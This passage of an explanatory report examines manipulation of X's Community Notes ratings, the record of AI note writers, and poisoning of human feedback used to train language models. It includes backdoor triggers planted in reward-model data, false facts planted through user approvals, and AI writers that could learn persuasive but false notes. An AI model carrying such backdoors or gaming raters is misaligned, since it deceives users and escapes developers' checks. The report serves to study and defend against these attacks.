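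| The same ten, plus one "Helpful" from the +0.5 camp | −0.26 | 0.48 | Yes |
| The same ten, plus one "Not Helpful" from a rater at −1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | Yes |

In the third row, everyone who rated the note liked it, but the algorithm attributes much of their approval to shared viewpoint. Another ten "Helpful" ratings from the same camp would leave the score at 0.28. The main strength of bridging is that an attacker can't succeed just by adding votes from one side. The fourth row shows the corresponding weakness, which is that a single rating that appears to come from the other camp raises the score more than any number from the first.

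A new rater's approval is also useful to an attacker. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) explains that the algorithm treats new raters as neutral until it has enough ratings to estimate their viewpoint. It therefore can't attribute their approval to loyalty to a camp. One "Helpful" rating from a neutral account would raise the score in the third row to 0.37.

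In the last row, a "Not Helpful" rating unexpectedly raises the note's score enough to cross the threshold. The line in the third row slopes because the algorithm attributes the −0.5 camp's approval to the note's viewpoint. It therefore predicts that someone further out on that side will like the note more. When that person rejects the note, viewpoint no longer explains the pattern, so the algorithm attributes the approval to the note itself. Selvam and colleagues discovered this effect and regard it as arguably undesirable. It requires existing raters with very similar viewpoints and a new rater further out in the same direction.

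X's own code applies the same size of penalty to every note, based on the average number of ratings. This holds down the scores of notes with few ratings, so the extra rating in the last row would barely change the score. One camp still could not win by numbers alone, because the note's intercept would stay below 0.30 however many raters at −0.5 approved of it.

### Good notes hidden by honest raters

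Truong and colleagues tested X's published algorithm on simulated ratings so that they would know the right answers and could count its mistakes. They assigned each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each of 10,750 raters a true leniency and viewpoint. They then generated about 1.84 million ratings from these values, with some random noise. The mix of ratings, and the number per note and per rater, matched X's real data. They ran the algorithm on these ratings and compared its decisions with the ones it would have made using the true values.

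The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. In the conditions tested, it hid more than 40 percent of the notes that should have been shown, although the paper elsewhere gives a figure of 30 to 40 percent for the most favorable condition. It hid more than 80 percent of them when raters differed widely in leniency. When the notes were politically polarized, almost 80 percent of those it showed should not have been shown.

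Missing ratings are probably a large part of the problem. In a smaller test with 2,000 notes and 2,000 raters, every rater rated every note, which does not happen on real platforms, and the algorithm hid only 1.3 percent of the notes that deserved to be shown. The notes in that test were also more uniform in quality, so missing ratings may not account for all of the difference. The result still suggests that the algorithm works well with complete ratings.

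Many of the mistakes also involved notes near the threshold for being shown. A note with a true helpfulness of 0.41 counts as deserving to be shown and one with 0.39 does not, though readers would hardly notice the difference. In the baseline condition, the notes the algorithm showed were on average only about 1 percent less helpful than the ones it should have shown. A developer who used "shown" and "not shown" as labels would teach a model many wrong distinctions near the threshold, and using the algorithm's score instead would lose less information.

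### When a minority marks down good notes

Truong and colleagues then made some of the raters hostile. These raters rated poor notes normally but swapped "Helpful" and "Not Helpful" on notes that deserved to be shown. They did not favor either camp. When about 12 percent of raters always did this, the algorithm hid every deserving note and showed only undeserving ones. When the hostile raters did this only about 70 percent of the time, the same failure occurred once they made up more than 20 percent of raters.

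The line-fitting example suggests why a minority is enough. Suppose every honest rater in both camps marks a note "Helpful", while a fraction h of all raters, spread evenly across the camps, mark it "Not Helpful". The intercept is then (0.66 − h)/1.15, which falls to 0.40 when h reaches 20 percent. Fewer attackers are needed if some honest raters also dislike the note. This calculation gives only a rough idea of the threshold because it keeps the raters' leniency and viewpoints fixed, whereas the full algorithm estimates them again after the attack.

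X has a filter meant to remove hostile raters, which drops anyone unless at least two thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's verdicts. In the simulation, it removed most hostile raters while they were few. At around 12 percent of raters, they began to change the verdicts, so their ratings matched and the filter let them stay. Truong and colleagues attribute the collapse to this, but in their supplementary results the error rates were much the same with the filter switched off. The failure therefore seems to lie mainly in the scoring, and a better filter of the same kind might not prevent it.

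The 12 percent figure probably overstates what uncoordinated bad-faith raters could do. Truong and colleagues describe these raters as acting independently, but each one knows every note's true helpfulness, so they all attack the same notes. Real bad-faith raters would disagree about which notes are good, and some of their false ratings would cancel out. The figure also comes from one simulated dataset per setting, while the results for coordinated raters are averaged over 100.

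### Coordinated raters who target one side

A political group would want to hide only the notes that hurt its own side, and Truong and colleagues cite reports that people on X already mark notes down for political reasons. In their second simulated attack, hostile raters marked down one camp's notes that deserved to be shown and rated everything else honestly. The algorithm began to hide more of the targeted notes when hostile raters made up about 5 percent of all raters, and it hid all of them at about 20 percent. Its treatment of the other camp's notes barely changed.

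This attack needs more people than the indiscriminate one, but it does more harm to anyone using the scores as ground truth. A model trained on them would learn to treat accurate corrections from one side as unhelpful, while its results on the other side's notes would look normal. The algorithm's errors were also no longer limited to notes of similar helpfulness. When 25 percent of raters were coordinated, the targeted notes that it still showed were on average less than half as helpful as the ones it should have shown.

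Hostile raters had to make up between 5 and 19 percent of all raters to hide 90 percent of the deserving notes on one side, depending on how the honest raters behaved. The attack was easier when honest raters were polarized, and when they mostly rated notes from their own camp or mostly from the other. Polarization and selective rating can both occur without manipulation, so sincere bias makes deliberate manipulation easier.

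When an attack suppressed one side's notes, the share of those notes shown fell from about 20 percent to 1 percent, while the share of other notes shown rose slightly. A platform could watch for such a drop, but it would have to know which side each note belongs to, and the algorithm's estimates of viewpoint became less accurate during the attack. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend an outside check on the notes' viewpoints. The drop would also be hard to distinguish from a real decline in the quality of one side's notes.

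### A viewpoint that an attacker can feign

Selvam and colleagues studied attackers who need far fewer accounts than the coordinated raters in that simulation because they exploit the way the algorithm learns viewpoints. The algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint only from past ratings, so a person who controls several accounts can give them different rating histories that make them look like people who usually disagree. When these accounts all approve of the same note, the algorithm counts this as agreement between opposing viewpoints. Selvam and colleagues call this synthetic consensus. The algorithm is working as designed on false information, so the attack requires no break-in or bug.

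They first checked whether an attacker could create such a spread of accounts. In a simulation on X's data, 100 invented accounts had viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4, wide enough to look like opposing camps. They then took real notes less than two weeks old, whose status X had not yet locked, and calculated the fewest extra ratings that would lift each above 0.40. The table shows how many notes needed fewer than ten ratings.

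| Note's starting score | Feigned viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Feigned viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated "Not Helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes not yet over the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is that 10.7 percent of below-median notes were vulnerable, but this assumes accounts with viewpoints as extreme as any on the platform. For the narrower range that the invented accounts reached, the figure is 7.0 percent. Nearly all the vulnerable notes were in the second-lowest quarter, just below the median, where between 13 and 20 percent were vulnerable, depending on the range of viewpoints. In the lowest quarter, at most 1 percent were. A few accounts could therefore promote a mediocre note, but rarely one that people from both camps had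 clearly rejected.

A low score also doesn't mean that a note is false. Selvam and colleagues had no independent judgment of the notes' accuracy, and Truong and colleagues' results suggest that many low-scoring notes are good but have too few ratings, so some of the notes in the table may have deserved to be shown. But a few accounts could choose which of these notes got through, which matters more to a developer.

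The attack could need somewhat more or fewer ratings than the table shows. Selvam and colleagues looked for the best extra rating one step at a time, which may miss a smaller set of ratings that would work, and they gave every account average leniency. But they also assumed that the attacker could place each account where it was most useful. When they moved the accounts randomly by up to 0.15, the attack needed at most one more rating in 99 percent of cases.

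### An estimated $30.50 per note

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note as

C = c_m + n_v × n_a × c_a + n_v × c_v.

Here c_m is the cost of analyzing the data, which is close to zero because X publishes everything an analyst needs. The attacker needs n_v ratings and must own n_a accounts, normally one, to cast each rating. Each account costs c_a, about $3 a month for a prepaid phone plan, because X requires a verified phone number. Each rating costs c_v, about 5 cents for ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. Ten ratings therefore cost 10 × $3 + 10 × $0.05, or $30.50.

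This estimate is too low for an attacker who has no accounts yet, because it counts only one month per account. X requires accounts to be at least six months old before they can rate notes, and paying for ten phone numbers over that time would cost $180. Giving each account a history of 100 ratings, as in the simulation, would add $50 of labor, for a total of about $230. An attacker who already owned suitable accounts would pay less. One who used the same ten accounts on 20 notes within that period would pay about $12 per note.

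Whichever figure one uses, the cost would not deter a company or a campaign. The attack costs more than Rasooly and Rozzi's five-point pushes on Manifold, but it can turn a hidden note into a displayed one. The estimate leaves out the risk of getting caught, which is probably the attacker's main concern.

### Safeguards outside the formula

Both studies left out most of the protections that X has built around the formula. Truong and colleagues included the filter for raters who often disagree with the verdicts, while Selvam and colleagues studied the formula alone. The two studies' results therefore don't show how often an attack on the live site would succeed.

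The safeguard most relevant to feigned viewpoints detects accounts whose ratings are suspiciously alike. X can drop their ratings or recalculate the scores without them. According to Social Media Today, a later extension also covers coordination between note writers and raters, and treats coordinated ratings as if they came from one user. Attackers who reuse the same accounts risk detection, since each shared target adds evidence against them. Ten accounts that act together only once would be much harder to identify.

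X also recalculates each score without the most active 0.1 percent of raters, and a note that scores poorly without them needs more ratings. This also mainly affects attackers who reuse their accounts. Another rule requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. This would stop a note that only one side had rated, but attackers can make their accounts appear on both sides, so Selvam and colleagues expect the rule to add only a few ratings to the number an attacker needs.

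Other protections depend on time. X's documentation from March 2025 describes a delay of at least 30 minutes before any new note appears. The delay can last up to 180 minutes if a statistical model predicts, partly from sudden bursts of ratings, that the note will soon lose its status. Once X displays a note, more people see and rate it, and the algorithm keeps updating its status (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026), so an attacker would also have to outweigh the new ratings. The studies left out these later ratings, which could defeat many attacks on conspicuous posts but would help less on posts that few people see.

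In response to their findings, Selvam and colleagues added a further check to X's system. Most attacks depend on raters choosing which notes they rate. X also asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. The new check calculates a second score from these solicited ratings alone. If this score differs too much from the overall score, X does not display the note.

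To pass the check, an attacker needs accounts among the people X happens to ask. If X asked 1 percent of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 accounts for each rating, or 1,000 for ten ratings. The cost per note would rise from $30.50 to about $3,000, or $18,000 with six months of phone plans. A well-funded campaign could still afford that, but coordinating 1,000 accounts without detection would be far harder than coordinating ten. The 1 percent rate is only an example, and the paper does not test how well the deployed check works. If few people answer X's requests, the second score will be imprecise, and the check will either miss attacks or block good notes.

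Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and a fifth was an intern there. Three of the four, including Keith Coleman, also helped write the RLCF proposal. Their main finding is awkward for their employer, which makes it more credible. Their reassurances about the safeguards serve the company's interest, so they deserve more caution, although outsiders can inspect the published code. Meta and TikTok give researchers no access to their algorithms or data, according to Truong and colleagues.

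A developer who downloads X's ratings doesn't automatically get these protections. If X catches a group of accounts and ignores their ratings, those ratings are presumably still in the public files. A reward model trained on the files would learn from the ignored ratings unless the developer ran the same checks. Using the note status that X locks after two weeks would avoid part of the problem, because by then other users have had time to respond and X has applied its safeguards. But RLCF needs the individual ratings, which the final status doesn't include.

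### Hiding notes and promoting them

In Truong and colleagues' study, corrupting the whole system takes a tenth to a fifth of all raters. Selvam and colleagues' attack takes fewer than ten ratings, but it changes only one note. X's public data in June 2025 included about 1.15 million raters. Twelve percent of them would be roughly 138,000 accounts, whose phone plans would cost about $415,000 a month. An attacker would need only 23 accounts to make up a fifth of the raters on a single note with 92 honest ratings, the average in the simulation.

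Selvam and colleagues also tried their attack in reverse and found that a handful of ratings could push many displayed notes below the threshold. Here, too, the real system differs from the formula. In some cases, a displayed note loses its status only when its score drops below 0.39. But raters can also give reasons for their ratings, such as unreliable sources, and enough complaints of this kind raise the required score from 0.40 to 0.50. An attacker who used these complaints might need fewer ratings than the study estimates.

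Most of X's safeguards protect against promotion but do little against suppression. The delay, the minimum number of ratings from each side and the check against solicited ratings all add conditions that a note must meet before X displays it. They cannot restore a good note that hostile raters have marked down, and each gives a borderline note another way to fail. Detecting coordinated accounts can help against both kinds of attack if X removes their ratings entirely. Suppression is also harder to notice than promotion, because users cannot see that a note is missing.

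Simulated and real ratings have different weaknesses as evidence. Truong and colleagues knew the intentions of their simulated raters, so they could count the algorithm's actual errors. But those raters follow the same simple formula that the algorithm assumes, with one dimension of viewpoint. This should make the algorithm's task easier, so its poor results with honest raters are worrying. Real ratings aren't generated by that formula, and they show which existing notes were close to the threshold, but they can't show which notes were accurate or how real users would have responded to the attack.

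### Changing how much each rater counts

Goyal and colleagues propose changing the formula so that some raters influence a note's score more than others. They add one number per rater, ρ, which measures how closely a person's ratings follow the quality of notes after the algorithm has removed the effect of viewpoint. The intercept term i_n becomes ρ × i_n, so a rater whose ρ is near zero hardly affects any score, however many ratings they submit.

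A test of the modified formula used 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On heavily rated notes, it needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings than the standard formula to reach the same accuracy. When simulated raters attacked notes from the opposing camp, the scores of those notes moved substantially less than under the standard formula. Needing fewer ratings also helps against suppression, because good notes spend less time below the threshold for lack of ratings.

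The filter that X uses to judge raters may itself make Community Notes easier to manipulate. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a related rule, introduced in September 2022, that lets people write notes only if their past ratings matched the final verdicts often enough. The share of raters in the smaller camp then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained moved closer to the center. People who were already active when the rule was introduced shifted more than those who joined later, which suggests that they adapted to it. Twitter changed owners in the same period, so other causes may have contributed. If dissenters conform to keep their privileges, the platform loses some of the independent disagreement that bridging needs, and a hostile group has fewer honest ratings from that camp to outweigh.

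Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead give more weight to raters whose behavior is stable relative to the formula's predictions, even if they often disagree with the majority. Their method predicted held-out ratings better than X's algorithm did, and it avoids penalizing dissent. However, an account built to feign the views of a typical member of a camp would be unusually predictable, so the method might give it extra influence. Goyal and colleagues similarly object to equating predictability with reliability, because a rater can be perfectly consistent while ignoring quality.

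Their own method also has a limit. They say it protects against naive attacks, in which hostile raters ignore quality. A patient attacker could rate thousands of ordinary notes sensibly, earn a high ρ and use that influence on the few notes that matter to them. This would take more time per account, and the attacker would first have to give the platform many honest ratings.

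## Bias and coordinated rating on Community Notes in use

Simulations show how few hostile raters could hide a good note, but not whether anyone tries. Outsiders can look for real attempts in X's public files, which link each account's notes and ratings through a pseudonymous identifier. The files don't show who runs an account or what their motives are.

### Two campaigns to hide notes

During the 2024 British election, five accounts worked together to remove notes from Conservative Party posts, according to an analysis by Indicator. They defended 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and by other accounts tied to the party and its candidates. The group marked down 97 percent of the corrective notes on those posts. The five also regularly added "No Note Needed" notes, which argue that a post needs no correction, and sometimes used identical text. Two of the accounts were active almost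 only during the election.

Indicator reports that a high proportion of the targeted notes eventually lost their helpful status, and that the 84 posts appear to have lost more visible notes than usual. The group did not always succeed, and some of its objections to the notes were correct. It is unclear who ran the accounts.

The repeated wording and the election-only accounts are better evidence of coordination than the 97 percent figure, which alone would prove little. A sincere Conservative who found the notes unfair might also have rated nearly all of them poorly.

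Five accounts could probably change the status of only some notes by themselves. In the data behind *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026), the average displayed note had 183 ratings, so five would be less than 3 percent. By the same rough arithmetic that put the threshold for hostile raters at 20 percent, five "Not Helpful" ratings out of 183 lower a note's score by about 0.02, and five out of 30 lower it by about 0.14. The group could therefore have hidden notes that scored barely above 0.40 or had few ratings, but it would have needed other raters to oppose a well-supported note too.

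In another campaign, in March 2025, a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful, according to CJR's *Get Noted* (2025). The note corrected the channel's own post on X, which claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. The note had earned helpful status in about three hours and lost it about a day after the appeal. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and one other. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, but many displayed notes lose their status without such an appeal. If it did work, X would have had trouble detecting the coordination, because the raters were presumably real people with no history of acting together.

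Both campaigns came to light through carelessness, because one group reused its text and the other asked for help in public. A group that planned privately, varied its wording and rated other notes honestly would be much harder to find, so the known campaigns are only a lower bound on how much coordinated rating occurs. Counting the notes that lose their status doesn't give an upper bound, because hostile raters can also stop a note before X displays it.

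### What happens after a note appears

Chuai and colleagues studied 437,396 notes and 35 million ratings from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of these notes and later withdrew 13,202 of them (30.2 percent). A developer who recorded each note's status when it first appeared would have labeled the withdrawn notes as helpful. Notes were more likely to be withdrawn if the post was about politics or health, or if its author was verified, had many followers or leaned left. The British network targeted politicians' posts, so some of the notes on those posts would probably have been withdrawn even without the network.

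To find out whose ratings changed, the researchers compared each rater's history with that of the note's author, then looked at the four hours before and after X displayed the note. The number of ratings rose by 39 percent at display, with a rise of 90 percent for notes that later disappeared and 17 percent for notes that stayed. Most of the new ratings were favorable, but raters who usually disagreed with the author became more negative. This shift was more than seven times as large for notes that later disappeared as for notes that stayed. These raters supplied only 7.9 percent of the ratings in that period.

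When Chuai and colleagues reran the scoring algorithm without the opponents' ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. They conclude that polarized or strategic rating explains the disappearances better than poor quality does, partly because opponents turned against notes that cited high-quality sources.

The rerun shows that the opponents' ratings affected the outcome, but not that the opponents were wrong. Removing the most negative ratings will always help the notes that received most of them, and a bridging algorithm is supposed to take into account ratings from people who usually disagree with the author. Chance probably also explains some of the losses, because some notes cross the threshold only when their first raters happen to like them, and later ratings lower the score. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate individual bias, partisan disagreement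 and coordinated manipulation with their data.

### Raters who favor their own side

In 2022, when Community Notes was still a small pilot called Birdwatch, Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found that contributors tended to write notes on posts by members of the other party, and to rate notes by members of the other party as unhelpful. X's bridging algorithm is meant to correct for this partisanship, but it can work only with the ratings it receives.

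Contributors also flag Republicans on X for misleading posts twice as often as Democrats (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025, *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*). This could mean that contributors are biased or that Republicans posted more misleading claims. PolitiFact, a professional fact-checker, similarly rates Republican statements false about three times as often as Democratic ones. Chuai and colleagues, who cite that figure, regard the cause as an open question. They also cite evidence that users who request notes, unlike those who write them, disproportionately target Democratic posts. The balance of a training set therefore depends partly on who chooses which posts to check.

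X's 2022 rule tying note-writing to agreement with past verdicts may also have made ratings less partisan. Alimohammadi and colleagues followed 1,202 people who were active both before and after the change. The correlation between a rater's rating and how closely the rater's viewpoint matched the note's fell from 0.792 to 0.525.

Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as conformity, although on its own it could look like fairer rating. They also found that controversial posts received fewer notes than other posts after the change. Only fairer rating would make the ratings a better guide to the truth, but a developer can't distinguish it from conformity using the ratings.

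### Corrections that never get a verdict

Most notes never get a verdict. The R Street Institute counted 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. Raters had judged 9.6 percent of them helpful and 4.0 percent not helpful, leaving 86 percent without a verdict. A developer who used only notes with a verdict would keep about 57,600 examples, 71 percent of them rated helpful.

Some notes lack a verdict because too few people rated them, and others because the raters disagreed. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, X's own team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54 percent of notes awaiting a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, effectively the minimum for helpful status. The R Street Institute, which examined only notes written by AI, attributes less than a third of the waiting notes to a lack of ratings and the rest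 to a filter that blocks notes with one-sided support. The two figures cover different notes, but both leave a large group of notes whose raters did not agree.

Even a well-documented correction can get stuck this way. On the night after the June 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary, the Associated Press's automated results feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, and a minute later it added the votes for the group that included Spencer Pratt. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates, and posts on X claimed that Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes. He actually received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals.

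*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made a false claim about the election and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes correctly refuted the claim, many with links to official results. The US attorney in Los Angeles, a Trump appointee, had also called it false. X displayed none of the 60 notes. The accurate ones had many ratings, but the raters were deadlocked. DiResta blames partisan distrust, which requires no fake accounts or secret planning.

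If a developer discarded notes like these, the training data would contain few corrections of the most divisive claims. If the developer instead counted every hidden note as a failure, training would penalize 51 accurate corrections. RLCF would not solve the problem, because it also rewards agreement between camps.

A developer could ask professional fact-checkers to judge a sample of the deadlocked notes. This would cost money and take time, but it would add examples that the crowd's verdicts leave out.

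### Comparisons with professional fact-checkers

The notes that X displays are often accurate, at least on some topics. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Chuai and colleagues cite experiments in which even fairly small, politically balanced crowds came close to the accuracy of professional fact-checkers. Notes also affect what people share, and one study found that reposts of misleading posts fell by 46 percent after X attached a note.

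Vaccine claims are a favorable test because authoritative evidence is plentiful. The crowd also isn't independent of professional fact-checkers, who are the third most cited source in proposed notes, according to figures the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2025) collected for Meta's Oversight Board. About one note in 27 links to them, and these notes are more likely to appear and appear sooner. Some notes therefore agree with fact-checkers only because the volunteers read the fact-checks. If platforms stop paying for professional fact-checking, the notes could become less accurate too.

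The main weakness is coverage. In a sample from the 2024 US election, only 29 percent of fact-checkable posts had a helpful note, according to Indicator. A third of the helpful notes were on posts that made no checkable claim. According to a Center for Countering Digital Hate investigation cited by Full Fact, 74 percent of the accurate notes on misinformation about that election never appeared. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* reports a similar gap around the 2024 European Parliament election.

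Coverage was still poor before the 2026 midterms. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that 93.1 percent of the false election claims it identified on X had no note (*X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, The Straits Times, 2026). Meta's version also displays few notes. By September 2025, Meta had published 900 of the 15,000 notes its users had written, according to Full Fact. Mantzarlis (2026) reviews that version's first US midterms in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* and concludes that amateurs behave differently from professionals.

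Some of these critics have a stake in the argument. Full Fact, for example, is a professional fact-checking organization and opposes replacing professionals with volunteers. Critics also choose which false claims to count and tend to choose political ones, which are the hardest for a bridging algorithm to handle. But several groups have found low coverage in different elections, so the general finding is probably right.

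A visible note is therefore much more informative than a missing one. Suppose half of a set of election posts are false, 6.9 percent of the false ones have a note, as in NewsGuard's sample, and none of the true ones do. A post without a note would still have a 48 percent chance of being false. A developer could reasonably use displayed notes as examples of good corrections, but should not treat posts without notes as true.

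### AI writers judged by the crowd

AI note writers are the closest deployed example of models whose success depends on this crowd signal. Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six that dominate the program.

Two studies compare AI notes with human ones. The R Street Institute compared all notes over seven months. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Their system used one language model to search for evidence and another to write the note. The table shows how often raters gave each reason, as a share of favorable or unfavorable ratings. The two studies average these shares differently.

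| Measure | All AI writers | All human writers | Field-test AI | Humans on the same posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes rated helpful and shown | 18.0% | 8.9% | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Favorable: good sources | 59.2% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unfavorable: argumentative or biased | 21.2% | 33.3% | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Unfavorable: note not needed | 50.6% | 42.4% | 36.6% | 25.7% |
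| Unfavorable: incorrect | 31.9% | 31.6% | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Timing explains much of the apparent contradiction in the first row. The field-test AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. A separate problem with the first comparison in the table is that almost 18 percent of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading, a kind of note that AI accounts cannot submit.

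The field-test AI's advantage also depended on the rater's politics. On a 100-point scale, its notes scored about 10 points higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but about one point higher among right-leaning raters. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71 percent of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note got the higher rating in 54 percent of the rest.

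A higher helpfulness rate does not show that AI notes are more accurate. Raters who disliked a note called it incorrect about equally often whether a person or an AI had written it. In the R Street Institute's data, AI notes received fewer unfavorable ratings overall, so raters called them incorrect in about 10 percent of all ratings, compared with 11 percent for human notes. AI notes had clearer advantages in neutral language and source quality. Good sources should make errors less likely, but raters can't report an error they haven't noticed. If a model became good at writing persuasive but false notes, as in helpfulness hacking, these figures could look the same.

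X's AI-drafted Collaborative Notes, the subject of *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), produced a well-sourced but misleading note about vote results in Los Angeles. On a viral post about Pratt, the drafting tool confirmed that results showed a batch with no votes for him, and cited NBC News and Wikipedia. According to DiResta, it had checked the screenshot instead of the claim. Raters did not approve the note, and the tool later corrected it. But they did not approve the accurate notes either, so their refusal is weak evidence that they had spotted the mistake.

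X's Community Writer, which produced 52 percent of helpful notes in June 2026, includes a version of the language model Grok with extra training on Community Notes data, according to Miller and colleagues. RLCF is only one form such training can take. The system also uses predicted or actual ratings to choose posts, select among drafts and delete notes that are unlikely to succeed. An attacker who changed the ratings could therefore affect later notes without changing the model's weights. X prohibits outside developers from using its content to train large general-purpose models, so its own models are probably the most exposed to manipulated ratings.

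X bases each AI writer's daily note limit on its hit rate, which is the number of helpful verdicts minus unhelpful ones, divided by all the notes that count. Deadlocked notes count if they have at least ten ratings. A writer with 20 helpful notes and 80 deadlocked ones that count has a hit rate of 20 percent and may submit 500 notes a day. If it adds 100 accurate notes on partisan rumors and they all deadlock with at least ten ratings, its hit rate falls to 10 percent and its limit to 50 notes a day. The rule saves volunteers' time, but it gives AI writers a strong reason to avoid rumors like the one about Pratt.

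## Corrupted ratings and votes in AI training and model rankings

X's AI note writers depend on ratings from one platform's volunteers, while most chatbots depend on ratings from paid workers and from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Researchers have corrupted such ratings on purpose, which is known as poisoning, and trained models on them. These experiments give direct evidence of how much of the distortion reaches the model.

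### From a comparison to a trained model

In the first stage of RLHF, the developer trains the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, usually on the assumption that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers. If 90 percent of raters prefer a correct answer to a false one, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. If a tenth of the raters are hostile and always pick the false answer, the correct answer's share drops to 81 percent and the gap to 1.45. The correct answer still wins. The order reverses only when hostile raters make up more than 44 percent of the people who judge that comparison, which is far more likely on an obscure topic than on a popular one.

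In the second stage, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. A hostile rater can take part only in the first stage, where they may write some of the prompts but can't write the answers. To affect the second stage, a false preference therefore has to carry over from the comparisons they judged to answers they never saw.

### A backdoor in the reward model

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a rater who wants to plant a backdoor, a secret word that switches off a model's safety training. They started with about 42,500 public comparisons in which people had picked the less harmful of two responses. They added the secret word to the prompt in some of these comparisons and reversed the choice.

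On prompts containing the word, corrupting 0.5 percent of the comparisons, or about 210, was enough to lower the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer response from 75 to 44 percent, which is worse than guessing. On ordinary prompts, its accuracy hardly changed even when a tenth of the data was corrupt, so a developer's usual tests would have missed the attack.

The language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. In models with up to 13 billion parameters, the backdoor survived both training stages only when about 5 percent of the comparisons were corrupt, ten times the share needed to corrupt the reward model. A smaller share was enough if the attacker concentrated on one harmful topic or the developer trained for longer on the same data. The experimental design also helped the attacker, because the second stage reused the prompts from the first, including the corrupted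 ones.

A backdoor only has to work for people who know the secret word, which also makes it hard to find. To make a model repeat a falsehood to everyone, an attacker instead has to change its answers to ordinary questions, which other people may check.

### False facts planted through user feedback

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested that second goal with an attacker who can only write prompts and approve or disapprove of the replies. They prompted a model so that it sometimes gave a true statement and sometimes a false one, and approved the false ones. They mixed this feedback with ordinary feedback and used it to train a model with 7 billion parameters. In one test, the falsehood was that an invented animal called a wag exists. Other tests used fake financial news and an insecure way of writing code.

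| Target | Corrupted examples | Type of question | Corrupted answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 51–65% (5% before) |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 81% (34% before) |
| False financial news | 100 of 10,100 | Two choices | 73% (34% before) |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 53% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% |
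| Invented animal or false news | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so ordinary testing would have missed this attack too.

A model that picks at random between two answers is wrong half the time, so the 51 percent result for the invented animal shows only that the model had stopped rejecting the falsehood. When Hillel and colleagues asked an open question such as "What is a wag?", the model went back to its original answer in every mixture with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40 percent of them were corrupt. The falsehood reached 16 percent of open-ended replies only when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were corrupt. The insecure code was easier to plant, probably because the model could already write both the secure and insecure versions, and training only had to change which one it favored.

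The training method also mattered. Most tests used a method that learns from single approvals and disapprovals. With another common method, which learns from pairs of answers, the model chose the falsehood about 11 percent of the time in the two-choice test and repeated it in 5 percent of open-ended replies. Hillel and colleagues call the two sets of results comparable, but 11 percent is far below the 51 percent found with the first method.

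An attacker who could write the training examples directly would succeed much more often. Under that assumption, the model chose the falsehood in 97 percent of two-choice questions and gave it in 93 percent of open-ended replies. The model's protection therefore came mostly from the limits on what an ordinary user can do.

Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of corrupted examples matters more than their share of the data. This seems to conflict with the algebra of shifted labels, which depends on the share, but the ordinary feedback in these experiments was about other subjects. Ten thousand honest ratings of recipes and essays do nothing to correct a false claim about the stock market. The effect depends on the attacker's share of the feedback on the topic, which was presumably close to 100 percent in these tests. On a real service, many honest users would also ask about the stock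 market, and some would reject a false answer, but few would ask about a small company or a local politician.

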